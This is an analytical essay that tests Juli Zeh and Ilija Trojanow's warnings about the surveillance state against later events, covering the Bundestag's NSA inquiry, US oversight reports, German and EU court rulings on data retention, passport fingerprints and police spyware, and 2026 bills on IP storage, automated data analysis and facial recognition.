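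The committee also examined the selectors, the search terms, such as phone numbers and email addresses, used to pick messages out of intercepted traffic. The NSA supplied selectors to the BND, which ran them and sent back the results. André Hahn of the Left party said there were more than 13 million of them at the peak. Over the years BND staff rejected some as improper, before or after use, and the committee wanted to see the list of rejected selectors. The government refused and appointed Kurt Graulich, a retired federal judge, to read it instead, as Will recounts in *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, an interview with Graulich. The Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in October 2016. Graulich found that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany by targeting European government offices on a considerable scale.

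The BND had done much the same with its own selectors. According to the Left and the Greens, it searched for the communications of friendly governments, European institutions, journalists and civil-society groups. Merkel said she had known nothing of this when she complained about spying among friends. The parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services told the Bundestag that the government had informed the panel far too late, and at first only in outline.

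### Did the services spy on Germans en masse?

Politicians drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Sensburg saw no sign of mass spying on Germans. Flisek said the committee had found individual cases in which German services breached German citizens' rights, but could not establish a "million-fold" breach. Hans-Christian Ströbele of the Greens told parliament that Snowden was right and that the NSA had spied on millions of people in Germany without cause.

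Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Flisek was talking about German citizens and German services. The opposition was also talking about the NSA and about foreigners, whose data the BND collected in much greater quantities. The dissent puts the flow from the BND's station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria at about 1.3 billion items a month, all of which went to the NSA. Most were metadata, such as connection data, and one telephone produces many such items, so we cannot work out from the total how many people they concerned. Warken pointed out that early press reports had wrongly described hundreds of millions of these items as data about Germans. She said the BND had gathered them abroad to fight terrorism and protect German soldiers in Afghanistan.

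Her correction removes the most alarming evidence that the BND was handing over the German population's data. But Sensburg's acquittal rests on incomplete evidence. The committee had not seen the NSA's selectors and had almost no files from the British, so it could not rule out that those agencies spied on Germans in large numbers. Die Linke and Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, on the opposing side, also admit that they could not establish how far the NSA directly conducted mass surveillance in Germany.

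On the scale of surveillance, the disclosures support Zeh and Trojanow's general warning better than their charge against the German government. Tempora alone shows that states collected the communications of people they did not suspect of anything. It was also not limited by manpower in the way the secret police were in Trojanow's story from Sofia, where they needed two dozen people to bug one flat. But nobody found evidence that the German government wanted to know about its law-abiding citizens as much as about troublemakers.

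Trojanow had admitted that he still used his Google account. The Snowden disclosures showed that the NSA obtained data from Google and other companies through PRISM, so information that customers had given a company voluntarily could end up with a state. Zeh's 2011 distinction between a state that compels people and companies that they are free to avoid is hard to maintain once the state can compel the companies. Flisek accused Google and others of forming a "cartel of silence" towards the committee.

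Eikonal also weakens the reviewers' most serious objection, that German courts usually stop what violates civil liberties. The BND had run the whole operation before the book came out, and nobody could challenge it in court because only a small circle knew about it. Ströbele said the worst moment of his work on the files was reading that the BND thought parliament's oversight panel must on no account find out.

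That is a grave failure of democratic control, but it does not confirm the book's claim that Germans do not live in a democracy. The press published the secrets, the opposition obtained an inquiry, and the chancellor had to testify for hours. Flisek thought that no country had examined its intelligence work so openly since the US Senate's Church Committee in the 1970s, though he was praising his own committee, which had to fight for many of its files. Even so, a state where such scrutiny is possible differs from the one Trojanow's family fled.

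### Does mass surveillance prevent attacks?

Neither Snowden's documents nor the inquiry settled whether the surveillance made anyone safer. Warken told the Bundestag that American help had more than once prevented something worse in Germany. US officials had spoken of 54 foiled attacks, but Koep-Kerstin, reviewing a book by two journalists from *Der Spiegel*, reports that only four of these cases held up.

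The most careful answer came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency whose members could read classified files. In 2014 it published two reports with very different conclusions.

In January the board reported on the bulk collection of phone records. It could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The board also held, by three votes to two, that the programme lacked a proper legal basis and should end. Congress ended it in 2015.

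In July the board reported on surveillance under Section 702, the legal provision behind PRISM, and judged it valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism included information collected under it. The board counted about thirty cases in which this information first alerted investigators to unknown terrorists or plots, and about twenty in which it helped an existing investigation. It considered the core of the programme lawful but thought some parts, such as searching the collected data for Americans' messages, came close to being unconstitutional.

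The programme that covered everybody achieved almost nothing, while the one that required a chosen target produced results. These findings contradict both the officials who credited every programme with saving lives and critics who think surveillance never does. They also support Trojanow's demand that somebody check whether such measures work. For German readers, the second report has a gap because the board concentrated on the rights of Americans, whereas Section 702 is aimed at foreigners abroad, including almost everybody in Germany.

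### BND law from 2016 to 2026

Parliament changed the law in late 2016, before the inquiry ended. The BND had been intercepting communications between foreigners abroad from German soil without an explicit statute, and the amendment supplied one. Sensburg praised it because the BND's president now had to order such surveillance in writing and the Chancellery had to confirm it, so future inquiries could establish who was responsible. Parliament also gave its oversight panel more staff. Hahn regretted that the law did not clearly end the practices the committee had uncovered. The journalist Meister was harsher, writing in *Three years NSA inquiry committee* that the inquiry had exposed law-breaking by the BND and that the result was "a massive upgrade" of surveillance.

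Foreign journalists and the organisation Reporters Without Borders challenged the new law before the Constitutional Court, which declared its rules on foreign surveillance unconstitutional on 19 May 2020. The judges held that fundamental rights bind German authorities even when they act against foreigners abroad, which the government had disputed. As in its 2008 ruling on online searches, the Court still allowed the method under stricter conditions. The BND could search foreign traffic without a specific suspicion, but the law had to limit the volume and purpose of the surveillance, protect journalists and lawyers, and provide independent oversight with powers like those of a court.

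The Bundestag passed a new version in March 2021, which took effect at the start of 2022. The law created an Independent Control Council, staffed partly by former federal judges, to review surveillance orders in advance. It also caps collection at 30% of the capacity of all the world's telecommunications networks, which is probably too high to restrain the BND much. In October 2024 the Constitutional Court objected to another power, which lets the BND search traffic between Germany and other countries for signs of cyberattacks. The court gave parliament until the end of 2026 to fix the rules.

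With that deadline approaching, the coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats brought a wider reform of the intelligence services to the Bundestag. *Geheimdienstkontrolle*, a series on the news site netzpolitik.org, covered the bill up to the eve of the vote. The coalition's late amendments would let the domestic intelligence service target organised crime and allow the BND to keep entering private homes inside Germany. Critics urged members to vote no, arguing that the bill provided too little oversight. The opposition also objected that the bill left the use of advertising data for surveillance unregulated, which would give the services access to information that companies had collected for marketing.

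## What became of the German laws the book attacked

While parliament was rewriting the BND's powers, courts in Karlsruhe and Luxembourg were reviewing the laws that Zeh and Trojanow had written about. The rules on data retention have changed the most.

### Data retention

On 2 March 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the mass complaint against data retention, brought by more than 34,000 people by the court's count. Seven of the eight judges found the law unconstitutional. The court split four to four on whether to void it at once or give parliament time to repair it. Because voiding is the normal consequence, the law was voided, and companies had to delete the records immediately.

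The judges accepted storing the records for up to six months but objected to how parliament had written the law. It set no binding, high standard for protecting the records from theft and misuse, and it did not list the serious crimes for which they could be used. Its rules for the police and the intelligence services were vague, and it gave people too little chance of learning that somebody had used their data. Parliament could order storage again if it secured the records properly and reserved them for serious crimes and specific dangers to interests such as life and liberty. Under the ruling, the authorities could find out which customer was behind a known internet address without a judge's approval, and the law did not have to limit such requests to a list of serious crimes.

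The ruling gave Zeh and Trojanow the result they wanted but did not accept their main argument, that everyone's data should not be stored at all. The judges were closer to their view on the effects of storage, which the court thought could cause "a diffusely threatening feeling of being watched". The judges added that the constitution forbids the state to record everything citizens do, and that each large store of data therefore leaves less room for the next, but they did not specify the limit.

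The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 8 April 2014, when it annulled the 2006 directive that had required data retention, partly because the directive covered people without even an indirect link to serious crime. German critics called this objection "general suspicion".

Germany nevertheless passed a second law in October 2015. It required companies to store connection data for ten weeks and mobile phone locations for four, but exempted email. Storage was to begin on 1 July 2017. The internet provider SpaceNet sued, and in June 2017 a higher administrative court in Münster found that the requirement violated EU law. A few days before the deadline, the Federal Network Agency, which supervises telecom companies, announced that it would not enforce the law. On 20 September 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that the law violated EU law despite its shorter storage periods,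 since even a few weeks of such records reveal a person's habits, movements and contacts. In 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the German authorities could not apply the law.

General storage of connection data therefore operated in Germany for a little over two years. Parliament had voted for it twice, but the mass complaint, a company's lawsuit and two sets of judges averted the outcome the book had warned of for this measure.

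### Did ending retention let criminals escape?

The Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg examined this question in a 2011 study for the Federal Office of Justice. Its researchers compared clearance rates from 1987 to 2010 (the share of recorded crimes for which the police identify a suspect). They looked at offences in which connection data should matter most, compared Germany with other countries, and interviewed police officers, prosecutors and judges.

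They found no drop in clearance rates that they could attribute to the end of retention. Switzerland had for years required companies to keep connection data for six months, yet its police did not solve systematically more of these crimes than the German police. The investigators they interviewed disagreed and described cases, especially on the internet, in which an IP address was the only lead and the provider had already deleted the matching customer record.

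These findings are compatible. A clearance rate covers a whole category of crime, including many cases in which nobody needs phone records, so it can fail to show a real loss in a small group of cases. The period studied was also short, because internet providers had to store data only from the beginning of 2009. That left fourteen months of full retention and less than a year of figures after it ended. The authorities kept no systematic record of how often requests had failed or what difference the data would have made, and the researchers treated their results as a snapshot. The study is good evidence against the claim that police work would collapse without retention, but it cannot rule out that retention helps with particular internet crimes.

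### The plan to store internet addresses

The current plan targets those crimes. The Court of Justice had left room in its rulings for storing IP addresses, the numbers devices use to connect to the internet. In April 2024, in a French case about copyright infringement, it allowed their general storage even for prosecuting less serious crime, provided that companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a person's private life.

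German politicians were slow to use this leeway. In January 2025 the legal affairs committee of the Bundestag recommended rejecting a Christian Democratic bill on IP storage, with the Social Democrats voting against it. By December the Social Democrats were governing with the Christian Democrats, and their justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, proposed IP storage herself. She hoped to end "a 20-year debate about freedom and security online", according to heise online's *Cabinet initiates new data retention*. The cabinet approved her proposal in April 2026, and the bill reached parliament in June.

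The bill would require internet providers to record for three months which customer was using which IP address, along with port numbers, since several customers can share one address. Unlike the law of 2007, it would not make companies record who phoned whom or where a mobile phone was. D64, an association for digital policy, welcomed that change but still called the bill a disastrous signal for fundamental rights. The bill also introduces "quick freeze" orders, which require a company to keep data relevant to a particular investigation instead of deleting them. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the *Länder*, wanted their domestic intelligence services to be able to issue these orders too, but the federal government refused in July.

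Supporters of the bill argue that an IP address is often the only trace an offender leaves. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) cites child abuse images, drug markets and online shops that sell nonexistent goods. The detectives' union BDK argues in *Kommt die IP-Adressen-Vorratsdatenspeicherung endlich?* (2026) that victims often report crimes late and that a usable lead may emerge only after several weeks. According to the BDK, its chairman said that anyone who still gives blanket warnings of a surveillance state is ignoring both the case law and the reality of police work.

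Opponents focus on the three-month storage period. Experts disagreed sharply at a hearing on 7 October, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said that the government had chosen the period arbitrarily, according to *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release from the Piratenpartei, which rejects data retention of any length. The press release also cites figures from a BKA evaluation of about 66,000 suspected cases involving child abuse images. The police could have traced about 85% of these cases to a connection with 14 days of storage, and about 90% with 26 days.

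Extending storage from 26 days to three months could therefore trace at most ten more cases in every hundred. In a set of this size, that is up to 6,600 cases, which is not negligible. But most of the benefit comes in the first two weeks, and the EU judges allow storage only for as long as is strictly necessary. Both the BKA and the government say that the figures do not automatically apply to other crimes, so the figures are not enough to show whether three months is justified for fraud. The government does not plan a separate evaluation and rejects an expiry date, so it may not learn whether it chose the right period. In a commentary for the Berlin daily taz, Christian Rath argues that longer storage could even slow investigations down, because short deadlines force the police to hurry.

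Investigators would need an initial suspicion but no judge's order to learn who was behind an IP address, and they could ask even about insults. These rules follow the Constitutional Court's 2010 ruling, but the civil-liberties association Digitale Gesellschaft (2026) still expects another series of long lawsuits. On 16 November 2026 the bill was still before the Bundestag, and the Piratenpartei was urging members of parliament to reject it. Even if the bill passes, it will revive only part of what the book attacked.

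### Passport fingerprints

Zeh based her complaint against the biometric passport on informational self-determination and proportionality. It failed without a ruling on its merits, and the fingerprint requirement stayed in force.

This argument was difficult to bring in a German court because the passport law carried out an EU regulation. The Constitutional Court does not normally review binding EU rules against the German constitution as long as the EU protects fundamental rights to a comparable standard. In the decisive case, Michael Schwarz wanted a passport in Bochum without giving fingerprints. A German administrative court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which upheld the regulation on 17 October 2013.

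The EU judges agreed that taking and storing fingerprints restricts the rights to privacy and data protection. They found this justified because the prints make it harder to forge a passport or use somebody else's. They accepted that the method sometimes fails, but held that this did not matter because it still catches more impostors than checking a passport without prints would. They also noted that the regulation provided for storing the prints only in the passport, and that anyone who feared a central database would have to challenge the law that created one.

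Since August 2021, Germany has also required two fingerprints in new identity cards, again because of an EU regulation. The Court of Justice annulled that regulation in March 2024 because the EU had adopted it by the wrong procedure, but found the fingerprint requirement itself lawful and left the rules in force until the end of 2026 at the latest. The EU adopted a replacement in 2025.

Zeh predicted that, without political resistance, there would be a Europe-wide database of citizens' fingerprints. This had not happened by 2026. German passport offices still delete their copies of the fingerprints after handing over the passport. Police forces in EU countries can check fingerprints against each other's files, but those files cover suspects, convicted offenders and crime-scene traces, not all passport holders.

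France has a central register with fingerprints from tens of millions of applicants for passports and identity cards. The Netherlands began to build one but gave up in 2011 after political opposition and technical failures, which suggests that Zeh was right to make her prediction conditional. The condition also makes the prediction hard to refute, because any missing database can be attributed to resistance. No mass movement against fingerprinting arose across the EU that could explain why the database was never built.

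The EU has done to foreigners much of what Zeh feared would be done to citizens. Eurodac has held the fingerprints of asylum seekers since 2003, and another system has stored those of visa applicants since 2011. In October 2025 the EU began to register visitors who need no visa, taking four fingerprints and a photograph at the border. A Canadian tourist may therefore be in a European fingerprint database that does not include Germans returning through the same airport, so Zeh's warning was wrong as a forecast about EU citizens.

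### The BKA law and online searches

The Constitutional Court first ruled on the BKA's new powers on 20 April 2016. It accepted that the BKA may use secret surveillance, including online searches, to prevent terrorism, but found many of the rules disproportionate. Some allowed surveillance on grounds that were too vague, some didn't protect intimate conversations enough, and some let the BKA pass data on too freely, including to foreign governments. The judges wanted an independent body to check material from online searches for private content before BKA officers used it. They let most of the law stay in force until the end of June 2018, and parliament replaced it before then.

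A second ruling, on 1 October 2024, concerned the replacement law, which let the BKA secretly watch people merely because they were in contact with a suspect. The judges required that such people have a closer connection to the danger themselves. They also objected to rules that let the police keep data on people once accused of a crime without properly assessing whether they were likely to be involved in future crime. Parliament had until the end of July 2025 to correct both problems.

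Meanwhile, in June 2017, the governing coalition extended the online search from preventing terrorism to ordinary criminal investigations. It added the power to the code of criminal procedure through late amendments to a bill originally about driving bans. The same amendments let the police use spyware for a narrower purpose, to read only current messages, before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. In 2021 parliament also gave the intelligence services this narrower power.

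The civil-liberties association Digitalcourage challenged the rules, and the Constitutional Court decided two cases on 24 June 2025. The court upheld the spyware powers of the North Rhine-Westphalian police because they served to prevent serious terrorist crimes. In criminal investigations, however, it banned the use of spyware to read messages when the offence carries a maximum sentence of three years or less. It also found the rule on online searches formally defective because parliament had not stated that such searches restrict the secrecy of telecommunications, but it kept the rule in force until parliament corrected it.

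Since 2019 the Federal Office of Justice has counted how often investigators use these powers in criminal cases. Judges order at most a few dozen online searches a year, and investigators carry out only some of them, typically about a dozen or fewer. Judges issue well over ten thousand orders a year for ordinary telephone and internet tapping. The statistics leave out the intelligence services and the BKA's work to prevent terrorism, so the true number is higher.

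The 2008 essay in *vorgänge* predicted that online searches would remain rare, and for criminal cases it was right. These figures don't suggest that the police read the hard disks of the population at large. But the worry that a power introduced against terrorists would later serve other purposes came true after only eight and a half years. Secret spyware is also harmful even when it is rarely used, because the police rely on security holes that remain open on everyone else's devices too.

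### Automated analysis of police data

The power to search separate police databases together, which hardly anyone discussed in 2009, may turn out to matter more than the laws the book attacked. Police forces keep data on suspects, vehicles, emergency calls and past investigations, for example, in separate systems. Analysis software searches these systems together and displays connections between people, places and events. Hesse has used such a program, supplied by the US company Palantir, since 2017. Zeh described the danger of linking records in this way in 2011.

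The Constitutional Court ruled on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg on 16 February 2023. It held that analysing data with software is a further restriction of informational self-determination, even if the police collected all the data lawfully, because the software can produce new knowledge about a person and come close to a full profile. The severity of the restriction depends on which data are used and what the software is allowed to do with them. Police records contain many witnesses, victims and people who happened to be nearby, and self-learning systems can produce results that officers cannot trace.

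The two laws let police run the analysis to prevent certain crimes without sufficiently specific signs that one was coming. The judges voided the Hamburg provision, which the police there had not yet used, and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to amend its own. Lawmakers may still permit the method, but for far-reaching analysis the police need facts that point to a specific danger to particularly important interests. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and methods the police may use.

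The federal government now wants the same tool. A first attempt, in 2024, failed in the Bundesrat. In January 2025, shortly before that parliament's term ended, the Social Democrats and Greens tried again with their *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der polizeilichen Befugnisse* (2025), citing attacks in Solingen, Magdeburg and Aschaffenburg. The present coalition government followed in 2026 with three bills. The main one is the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). A companion bill on terrorism, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (2026), needs the Bundesrat's consent. The third, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), would add similar powers to the code of criminal procedure.

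The government argues that the police cannot otherwise cope with growing amounts of data, and that during an attack they must find connections quickly. Under the main bill, the BKA could run an analysis if facts point to one of the serious crimes for which telephone tapping is also allowed. To prevent a crime, it would need facts suggesting that a particular person will commit one within a foreseeable time and in a way that is at least roughly known. The crime would also have to threaten the state, people's lives or freedom, or valuable property. This wording closely follows the Constitutional Court's formulas.

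The bill forbids discriminatory algorithms and decisions that harm a person and rest solely on the software's output. It also forbids connecting the software directly to the internet or to registers outside police and criminal justice, though officers could query other state registers, even automatically, and add the results. The BKA's president, a deputy or a legally qualified official could order an analysis without a judge's approval. The BKA could also use personal data to train software, including self-learning systems, and pass such data to private companies for this purpose. The government expects licences, operation and maintenance of the analysis system to cost 20.7 million euros in 2027 and 27 million by 2030.

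### Searching the internet by face

The main bill would also let the BKA search publicly accessible internet pages for a face from a photograph, for instance that of an unknown suspect. It could do so only if the crime was serious and other methods were hopeless or much harder. It could not search live footage, and would have to delete the data at once unless they gave it a lead. It could also use these searches to identify or find people who are not suspects. When acting as the central office for the German police, the BKA would need a court order only if it commissioned an organisation outside the EU to do the search.

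The EU's AI Act complicates this plan, because it prohibits building facial recognition databases by collecting images from the internet indiscriminately. At a hearing on 21 September, the BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, said the police could use outside providers such as the face search engine PimEyes instead of collecting the images themselves. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, objects that these providers violate the same act. The Bundestag's research service and an expert writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch both concluded that such a search is impossible without a database. If they are right, the police could carry out the searches the bill permits only by using a database that someone else had built illegally.

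Alexander Poitz, a police union representative at the hearing, praised the bill for distinguishing public data from protected private communication. Most of the eight experts wanted changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the plans. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at the federal university for public administration, said that automated analysis was probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had had to decide on in 25 years, and that it still needed basic work. Those 25 years include nearly every law discussed in the book. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a group that brings test cases on civil liberties, had already called the draft on criminal procedure largely unconstitutional. Baack (2026) reported in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* that more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against the package by July, about two and a half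 times the number who had signed Zeh's open letter by September 2013.

Parliament moved faster on a separate law for the Federal Police, which guards borders, railway stations and airports. The version before the Bundestag in July included real-time facial recognition and checks without specific grounds, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026). The bill needed an absolute majority of all members, which it did not get in that vote. On 25 September the Bundestag passed it with the required majority and the Bundesrat agreed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

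The federal data analysis powers were still at the planning stage on 20 October, when the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) summarised a government answer about them, so it is undecided whether the book's warning will come true at that level. Police in Hesse already link their records, under rules that the state rewrote after the Constitutional Court's ruling.
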